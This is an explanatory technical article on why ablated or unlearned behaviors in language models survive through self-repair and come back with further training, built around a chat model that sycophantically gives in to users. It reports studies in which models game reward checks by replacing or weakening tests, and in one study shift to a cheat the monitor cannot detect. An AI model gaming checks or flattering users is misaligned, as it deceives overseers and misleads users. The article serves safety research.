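A search for circuits can work despite considerable self-repair because, as Rushing and Nanda argue, a few components matter far more than the rest. Suppose one head adds 1.0 to an answer's logit and a typical head adds 0.02. If later changes restore 70% of the loss, ablating the first head still lowers the answer's logit by 0.3, fifteen times the typical head's contribution, so the developer will still find the right head.

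With the same numbers, a fix can fail. If "right" leads its rival by 0.5 logits and the head contributes 1.0, the developer would expect the ablation to leave "right" 0.5 behind. With 70% repair, the lead falls by only 0.3, so "right" stays 0.2 ahead and the model gives in as before. The ranking of the heads stays the same if every effect shrinks by a similar proportion, but whether a fix works depends on how much support for the behavior remains.

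Rushing and Nanda also warn that repair can be complete, or more than complete, on certain narrow sets of prompts. A developer trying to fix a flagged behavior is usually working on such a narrow set. In the chat model, the set is conversations in which a user disputes a correct answer.

A component's importance in the intact model is also a poor guide to which components will take over the behavior after an ablation. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by the effect of zero-ablating each one alone. The documented backup heads ranked above other heads only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The heads at the top of such a ranking are still good candidates for a first ablation.

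### Tests of how the rest of the model responds

Researchers can separate self-repair from redundancy by holding later components at their outputs from the intact run during the ablation, as Gong and colleagues did in GPT-2 Small. If the behavior survives the ablation alone but disappears when those components are held fixed, changes in them were sustaining it.

This test needs a comparison with other components, because holding any part of a damaged model fixed may affect the output. After ablating the name movers in GPT-2 Small, Gong and colleagues held the eight documented backups fixed, which lowered the correct name's lead by a further 0.57 logits. Holding eight random heads fixed instead lowered it by 0.27 on average, but with a spread of 0.37 between sets of prompts. Without this comparison, a developer might have attributed the whole 0.57 to repair.

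The test is also easier to apply to a late head than to a feature in the middle of the model. A feature there affects the output mainly through later components, so clamping it will have little effect on the output if the developer holds all of those components fixed. The developer should hold only the suspected compensators fixed and let the components that normally use the feature respond.

Path patching can show which components those are. It changes a component's output for one chosen later component, while everything else receives the original. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to distinguish two arrangements that look identical in ordinary experiments. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads A and strengthens or cancels its signal. Disabling B removes A's effect on the output in the first arrangement but not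 in the second. Path patching still can't replace running the ablated model.

Changing the replacement value tests whether a result depends on one kind of ablation. An effect that appears only with zeros, for example, may be a reaction to the zeros themselves. Gong and colleagues repeated their single-head ranking with zeros, averages, values from other prompts, and random values with a similar distribution. The documented backup heads ranked above other heads between 60% and 75% of the time, depending on the replacement.

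Varying the strength of an intervention, as Ahmad and colleagues did, gives more detail. If a behavior weakens steadily as its feature does, it probably depends on that feature. If it changes only under an extreme negative clamp, as with the question about bats, the clamp may be overpowering the model instead of removing something the model used. Varying the strength can also reveal that components share work. In models whose verdict relied mostly on two neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that weakening both produced a larger response in later units than weakening either one. When the neurons were weakened only slightly, the response exceeded the sum of the two separate responses. They attribute the excess to the signal that the untouched neuron still carries when only one is weakened. But varying the strength of an intervention on one component can't reveal a separate route unless the developer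 also intervenes on that route.

### Ablating several parts

Joint ablation is the direct test for components that compensate for each other, but there are too many combinations to test them all. A model with 1,024 attention heads, such as Llama 3.1 8B, has 523,776 pairs of heads and about 178 million sets of three. Gong and colleagues needed three minutes on one graphics processor to ablate each head of Llama 3.1 8B once, using 48 prompts. At that speed, testing all pairs would take about a day, and testing all sets of three would take about a year. Chen and colleagues describe the search over combinations as an NP problem, a class that includes many problems with no known fast solution. There are far more SAE features than heads, so testing every combination of features is even less realistic.

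Gong and colleagues avoid most of this cost with the ranking they used to find the backup name movers:

growth = effect of ablating a component after the first set is gone − its effect in the intact model

A component that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, while a backup scores high. The method needs about two runs of the prompts per candidate. It took 283 runs on GPT-2 Small, compared with 567 for testing each candidate with each name mover separately, and six minutes on Llama 3.1 8B. The method was also less sensitive to the replacement value. Documented backups ranked above other heads at least 94% of the time with all four replacements.

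The ranking still contains errors. Only four of the eight documented backups ranked in the top eight heads, and six ranked in the top twenty. The method also predicted repair less well in other circuits. In twelve further tests, the researchers measured how much of the repair disappeared when they held each head fixed, and compared this with the growth score. The correlation was positive in eleven tests but averaged only 0.12 overall.

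Measuring growth can also miss backups when several of them are each enough for the behavior. Suppose three components are each enough. After the developer ablates the first, ablating either of the others alone changes nothing because the remaining one still produces the behavior, so both have a growth of zero. The backups in GPT-2 Small were visible because ablating each one made some difference after the name movers were gone. When several backups are each sufficient, the developer needs another way to group them before testing.

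A developer can also rerun the original search on the model after the ablation. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this test for circuits that represent whether something is alive. After the researchers removed the original circuit, the same search found no strong, compact replacement in any of four models. This is some evidence that the circuit had no small backup. The researchers caution that a backup could be spread over many more connections, or might appear only with other data or another measure of success.

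One way to choose a group of SAE features is to look for features that are active together. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, built such groups from a handful of prompts. Some groups represented concepts, such as a country, and others relations, such as "capital city of". Ablating a group changed the model's answers predictably, and strengthening it produced answers that fitted its concept or relation. The groups captured concepts and relations more fully than single features did, while remaining specific to them.

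Grouping features by activity helps with split features that are active on the same text, but it can miss absorption, where the general and specific features are not active together. It can also miss later-layer features that become active only after the clamp.

Components that are active together also may not share a role. Gong and colleagues found that heads whose activity rose and fell with that of the name movers included most of the documented backups. They then ablated the name movers along with the eight heads that tracked them most closely. The effect on the correct name's lead was less similar to that of ablating the documented backups than when they used eight random heads. A developer should therefore test a proposed group by ablating it, rather than rely on the features' activity alone.

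Adding components to an ablation also adds to the damage. Gong and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions on unrelated text moved from those of the intact model, using KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. Each row adds eight heads to the ablation of the three name movers:

| Heads added to the ablation | Change on unrelated text |
|---|---|
| Documented backups | 0.09 |
| First eight by growth | 0.14 |
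| Random heads | 0.24 |
| Eight with the largest effects after the first ablation | 0.47 |
| Next eight by growth | 0.86 |

The next eight heads on the growth list did about six times as much damage as the first eight, so continuing down the list to be thorough could do far more harm than good. Choosing heads by their effect in the damaged model, without subtracting their effect in the intact one, was also damaging because it favors heads that many tasks depend on.

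An ablation that broadly damages a model can look like a successful fix. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that indiscriminately breaking a model makes its predictions more uniform, which lowers whichever answer was ahead. In the chat model, this would narrow the lead of "right" without affecting the mechanism behind the behavior. Ablating the same number of random features or heads shows how much of the improvement comes from damage alone.

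### Whole replies and new prompts

These tests usually measure one token on a fixed set of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that such results don't show what happens on other kinds of prompts. A fix also has to hold beyond the first few words of a reply.

The developer therefore has to have the repaired model write complete replies to prompts that were not used to choose the components. These prompts should cover other phrasings, subjects and conversation lengths. The developer also has to score what the model does, since a model that avoids the words "You are right" may still use the user's wrong figure.

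The number of prompts matters as much as their variety. If the model keeps its answer in all 20 randomly chosen conversations, it could still give in up to about 14% of the time, at a 95% confidence level. Testing whole replies can reveal failures whatever their cause, but it doesn't explain them.

### Testing the fix in the chat model

For the chat model that gives in to users, whole replies are the best place to start, because they show whether there is a failure to explain. The developer needs some conversations in which the user disputes a correct answer and others in which the user correctly points out a mistake. Without the second kind, the developer could mistake an ablation that makes the model reject valid corrections for a successful fix.

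The company has ablated the head and clamped the feature together, so the next step is to test them separately. Suppose the average lead of "right" over its closest rival is as follows, with two possible sets of results:

| Ablated | Lead if the two cover for each other | Lead if the feature acts through the head |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Feature only | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Head only | 1.4 | 0.3 |
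| Feature and head | −0.3 | 0.1 |

In the first set, the separate effects are 0.3 and 0.6, but the joint effect is 2.3. Either ablation alone would look almost useless, and the fix needs both. In the second set, the separate effects are 1.8 and 1.7, but the joint effect is only 1.9. The second ablation adds little except possible side effects, and "right" is still slightly ahead, so some of its support must come from elsewhere. Path patching from the feature to the head could confirm that the head reads the feature.

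Suppose the company finds the first set of results. It then repeats the joint ablation while holding the components after the head at the outputs they had in the intact model, and the lead falls to −1.2. Those components normally restore 0.9 logits of the lead, so the fix has a smaller margin than the direct effects imply. If "right" started with a lead of 2.5 in another conversation and the ablation again removed 2.3, "right" would stay ahead and the model would still give in. Replacing the head's output with an average instead of zeros would show whether the result depends on the replacement value.

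The company could now retest the other heads with the feature and the first head disabled. If another head has become important, the company can add it to the ablation and rerun both kinds of conversations. Suppose this lowers the lead to −1.0 but also makes the model reject half of the users' valid corrections. The extra head evidently helps the model concede when it should, so disabling it does more harm than good.

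The developer might then find, from reading whole replies, that most remaining failures are disputes about arithmetic. The developer should check whether the clamped feature was active in those conversations before the clamp. If it was off, clamping it at zero changed nothing there, and looking for self-repair would waste time. A feature specific to arithmetic disputes is a better candidate, and the developer can test it alone and together with the existing ablations.

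Each of these changes adapts the fix to conversations the company has already seen, so the company needs to test the final version on conversations it hasn't used to choose features, heads or clamping values. If the model never gives in to a wrong objection in 300 such conversations, the true rate is probably below 1%, but this estimate applies only to conversations like those tested.

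## Does the behavior come back when the model is trained further?

The compensation described so far happens while the model's weights stay fixed, and it ends when the ablation does. Further training changes the weights, so a behavior removed by ablation can return through parts of the model that hardly contributed to it before.

This matters because companies often keep training a model after fixing it. The developer of the chat model might ablate the head and the feature one month and fine-tune the model on new conversations the next.

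### Why training can restore a lost function

Training scores the model's errors with a number called the loss. For each weight, gradient descent calculates how a small change would affect the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Suppose a behavior's strength is u + v, where u comes from a component that the developer will ablate and v comes from another path. Suppose also that the loss is lowest when the total is 1:

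loss = ½ × (1 − u − v)²

change in v at each step = 0.1 × (1 − u − v)

With u = 0.9 and v = 0.1, the total is already 1, so v doesn't change. If the developer ablates the first component and keeps it ablated, the total drops to 0.1 and v grows, reaching about 0.69 after ten steps and 0.89 after twenty. This regrowth requires no mechanism for detecting damage. The behavior still lowers the loss, so training strengthens any intact path that supports it.

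Training strengthens a path faster if the path already works a little. If v is the product of two weights, p × q, each weight changes in proportion to the size of the other. Neither changes when both are zero, and growth is slow at first when both are small. Training is therefore likely to rebuild a function from parts that already do something similar.

How likely the chat model is to start giving in to users again depends on what the new training rewards. If the company trains it on ratings from users who like to hear that they are right, giving in will lower the loss again. Training on document summaries doesn't directly reward giving in.

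### Relearning after pruning

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied this with older language models that they had fine-tuned to label names of people, places and organizations. To remove the concept of place names, they ranked all neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, and pruned the top half by setting those neurons' weights to zero. They then retrained the models on the labeling task.

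The table gives the models' F1 scores for all kinds of names. An F1 score combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
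| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability, then regained nearly all of it within two epochs. The results for DistilGPT2 are harder to interpret. Pruning random neurons hurt it far more than pruning the place-name neurons, so the top-ranked neurons don't seem to be the ones this model needed most. It also ended up performing better than before pruning, which suggests that the original three epochs of fine-tuning had left room for improvement and that part of the "recovery" was ordinary learning.

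Lo and colleagues then repeated the ranking to see which layers now represented the concept. In DistilBERT, the last layer originally held 22% of the neurons that responded strongly to place names, more than any other layer. After pruning and retraining, it held 9%, while layer 4's share had risen from 14% to 20%. The concept also moved to somewhat earlier layers in DistilGPT2, but in GPT-2 it spread fairly evenly across layers.

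The neurons that took over had often responded to related words before retraining. One DistilBERT neuron at first responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". It then began to respond to "Damascus", "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well, and after eight epochs it still responded to the first two. Lo and colleagues call such neurons "primed" for relearning, though they warn that the relationship between a neuron's old and new concepts isn't clear. If the chat model relearned to give in to users this way, the developer's list of components would be out of date. The new components might also be harder to ablate, since each would also do something else.

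The retraining data contained labeled place names, so the loss directly rewarded the concept that Lo and colleagues had removed. Their experiment shows how quickly a model can relearn a function when trained on it directly, but not that the function would return under unrelated training.

### Training around damaged weights

In *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026) damaged five small models with 70 million to 500 million parameters. They corrupted one attention head, rescaled the output weights of two MLP layers and perturbed some of the MLP weights, rather than removing a concept. The models had to complete a sentence with the right adjective from a pair such as "hot" and "cold", after a distracting first clause.

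They then trained the damaged models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes the existing weights and trains a small number of added ones, called an adapter. Its training set here had only 32 examples:

| Stage | Mean accuracy of the five models | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| Before damage | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| After damage | 24.9% | 1.0% |
| 25 training steps | 63.2% | 22.9% |
| 100 steps | 72.0% | 38.5% |
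| 200 steps | 77.0% | 44.3% |
| 500 steps | 82.9% | 44.3% |

A hundred training steps brought the average back to its original level, but the weights did not return to their original values. On a scale where 0 means fully restored and 1 means as damaged as before, the weight error stayed at about 1.0 throughout. The adapter had learned to produce the right answers despite the damage. A developer who checked only whether the ablated weights were still disabled would miss this kind of recovery.

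Recovery also varied widely around the average. Pythia-70M stayed far below its original accuracy. Some of the other models went well beyond theirs, so the adapters taught the task as well as compensating for the damage. Recovery on one task can also leave a model worse at others. In a separate test with damage to MLP weights only, an adapter raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on the task from zero to 90%, but the model's perplexity on technical sentences was more than twice that of the undamaged model.

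Bolla and colleagues also caused failures by training models instead of damaging them directly. In four of the models, fine-tuning on unrelated material reduced mean accuracy on the adjective task to 34.9%, and 25 steps of training with an adapter then raised it to 74.6%. The models had apparently lost little that was hard to relearn, despite their low scores.

### Fine-tuning after unlearning

The speed of relearning can show how much an intervention has really removed, if there is a baseline to compare it with. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared it with the speed at which a model learns a subject that was largely missing from its training data. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to keep them ignorant of biology. For one model, they used all the articles in training and then applied RMU, the unlearning method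 that distorts a model's activations on chosen material. For another, they removed the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment before training.

They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. The RMU model needed 50 steps, while the model trained on filtered data needed 350. RMU had made the model perform badly on biology, but most of what the model needed to perform well must still have been in its weights.

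Later training may undo such an intervention even when that training is unrelated to the removed subject. Shilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on unrelated tasks brought suppressed information back. One plausible explanation is that unlearning often adds something that blocks the knowledge, and further training can disturb the block without reteaching the knowledge.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) suggests that pruned models relearn so fast because it is very hard to find exactly the right weights in a finished model. One response is to intervene during training, either to stop the model from using certain directions or to decide in advance where it will store a function.

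### Ablating directions during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes chosen directions from the model's activations while the model learns. If d is a direction of length 1 and h is the residual stream at some layer, the intervention replaces h with

h − (h · d) × d

The result has no component along d, whatever h was. Writing more of d into the stream before this point therefore doesn't change the output, so training produces no gradient to strengthen the weights that write it. Training can still change the output through any other direction.

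*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a test of this operation on emergent misalignment. The researchers found a subspace, a small set of directions, associated with the misaligned persona and removed it from the residual stream on every forward pass during fine-tuning. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to general questions 0.0% of the time, compared with 27.5% when they removed a random subspace of the same size.

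The persona subspace overlapped considerably with the direction for the model's normal role as an assistant, so removing the subspace might have worked by disrupting that role. But when the researchers excluded the assistant direction from the ablation, the rate was still 0.0%. Applying the same projection to the weight updates instead of the activations had no effect. Perhaps the model already had weights that wrote the persona into the residual stream, and training only had to activate them more strongly.

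In this experiment, the model didn't find another route to misalignment by the end of the fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did see one appear. Their method uses a penalty in place of ablation. Working mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, they first selected SAE features by steering, much as the OpenAI researchers had found the toxic persona feature. During fine-tuning, they ran a frozen copy of the original model on the same text and penalized any increase in those features:

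penalty = (activation now − activation in the original model)² if the feature has become stronger, and 0 otherwise

If a feature's activation was 2 in the original model and is now 5, the penalty is 9. If it is now 1, there is no penalty. For features that misalignment weakens, the rule is reversed. The model can still use all these features at their original strength, which ablation would prevent.

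The training data consisted of bad advice on a single subject, such as finance, and the goal was for the model to learn to give that advice without misbehaving elsewhere. A strong penalty reduced general misalignment by an average of 93% across six subjects. Incoherent answers became 2.7 percentage points more common, and performance on the bad-advice task fell by about 4%.

Misalignment came back with prolonged fine-tuning, even though the penalty was still applied. Ustaomeroglu and Qu present evidence consistent with the model shifting to other features or layers with a similar function, and changes to the method only partly restored its effect. We would expect this from the example with u and v. If general misbehavior helps a model give bad financial advice, training will strengthen any feature that produces that misbehavior and isn't penalized. A short test can end before those features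 are strong enough to bring the misalignment back.

### Confining a function to known weights

Gradient routing instead lets the model learn the unwanted function, but in a part of the network that the developer chooses and can later delete. Normally, every training example can update every weight. Gradient routing blocks or weakens certain examples' updates to certain parts of the network, although all parts still contribute to the prediction.

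Cloud and colleagues applied this to a language model with 28 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They wanted to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands, which made up a fifth of the data. They added extra neurons to some layers and trained the model from scratch. On selected words in the forest stories, they slowed or reversed learning in the original parts of those layers, so that most of the learning happened in the extra neurons. They then deleted these neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories to repair general damage.

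The test for relearning was to retrain the model on 64 forest stories. When every forest story in the original training data had been labeled, gradient routing was no more resistant to relearning than RMU, after adjusting for the general damage gradient routing does to the model. A model that had never seen forest stories was the most resistant. When some forest stories were unlabeled, gradient routing did better than filtering, because filtering leaves every unlabeled story in the training data.

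Cloud and colleagues attribute this advantage to "absorption". Training on the labeled stories creates useful features in the extra neurons, and these features also help predict the unlabeled stories. This reduces the remaining prediction error, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the model to learn the same thing. In the earlier example, v likewise hardly grows before the ablation, as long as u supplies most of the behavior.

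They also tried the method on a model with 700 million parameters, using 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen neurons increased the loss by 1.69 on texts about dangerous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so these neurons affected much more than virology. After fine-tuning on ordinary text and then on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.182 above its original level on biology and 0.032 above it on ordinary text. This means that the model's typical probability for the correct next token was about 17% below its original level on biology and 3% below it on ordinary text. The method had removed something specific, but a little training repaired most of the initial damage.

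Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version. In each layer of their Wikipedia model, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Biology articles could update only these weights. On a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off during training, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

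This model took 350 steps to relearn biology, seven times as many as the RMU model, but it needed about 5 or 6% more computation to reach the same performance on general topics. The model trained on strictly filtered data also took 350 steps to relearn biology, and the one trained with only the articles labeled as biology removed took 325.

Matching the filtered model is a good result, but it is the most that deletion can achieve. A model that has never learned biology can still learn it, so deleting the right weights slows relearning without preventing it. Shilov and colleagues also expect that users could restore some of the missing ability by putting the information in the prompt.

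In a second experiment, they measured how much the rest of the model learned from unlabeled examples. They trained models on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove the Spanish. In a model with 64 million parameters, 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish taught the remaining weights only as much as about 1 million tokens would have taught an ordinary model. This leakage decreased as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but these models are far too small to show what would happen in a commercial one.

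### Removing a disposition

There is much less evidence on whether training can confine a tendency, such as giving in to users, to known weights than there is for knowledge, such as biology or place names. Cloud and colleagues ran an early test in a grid-based game where they wanted an agent to reach diamonds and not ghosts, but could only sometimes see which it had reached. With ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid ghosts when they were watching and to go to nearby ghosts when they were not. With gradient routing, it learned to seek diamonds and ghosts in separate modules, and the researchers could steer it towards diamonds by disabling the ghost module.

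In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to reward hacking in language models, where a model earns a high reward in ways its developers did not intend. They trained Qwen3-8B to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target value. The model also had to return the code that tested its answer, and it received the full reward if the answer passed. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the check that it had used each number once, or by changing the problem to an easier one. An automatic monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

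Penalizing the attempts that the monitor flagged stopped that kind of cheating completely. But here too, the model learned another way to get the reward. It removed the check on the numbers in about 26% of its attempts, and the monitor flagged no cheating.

Ward and colleagues' alternative leaves the reward unchanged. They add two adapters to the model, one to keep and one to delete. Flagged attempts update only the adapter they plan to delete, while all other attempts update both. They also train the model with only the adapter they plan to keep, on a separate set of programming problems that don't allow cheating, so that it works well without the other.

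Before the deletion, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of its attempts. Afterwards, it almost never cheated in any way. It also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training on a version of the task that ruled out cheating. When every attempt updated both adapters, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts after the deletion, so adding and deleting an adapter isn't enough without the routing.

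The kinds of cheating the monitor couldn't detect were no more common after this training than before. The model had no incentive to hide its cheating, because being flagged didn't reduce its reward. Absorption probably also helped, since replacing the test already earned the full reward. But if a company kept training the remaining model on the same flawed reward without routing, cheating would again increase its reward, and the remaining weights could learn it.

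The developer of the chat model could use the same approach in the next round of training, with a monitor that flags conversations in which the model abandons a correct answer. This would be harder than in the number task because accepting a valid correction probably shares much of its mechanism with giving in. If both end up in the adapter that the developer deletes, the model will lose both.

It's also uncertain how fast a disposition would return, because the measured relearning times are for knowledge and narrow tasks, mostly in models with well under a billion parameters. A model has to learn many facts to become good at biology, but it may need only a few examples to start agreeing with users again, since it already knows how to agree. The developer could test this by fine-tuning both the repaired model and a comparable model that never had the habit on a small set of conversations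 in which the assistant gives in. If the repaired model returns to its old rate of giving in after far fewer steps than the other model needs to reach that rate, much of the mechanism has survived the ablation.
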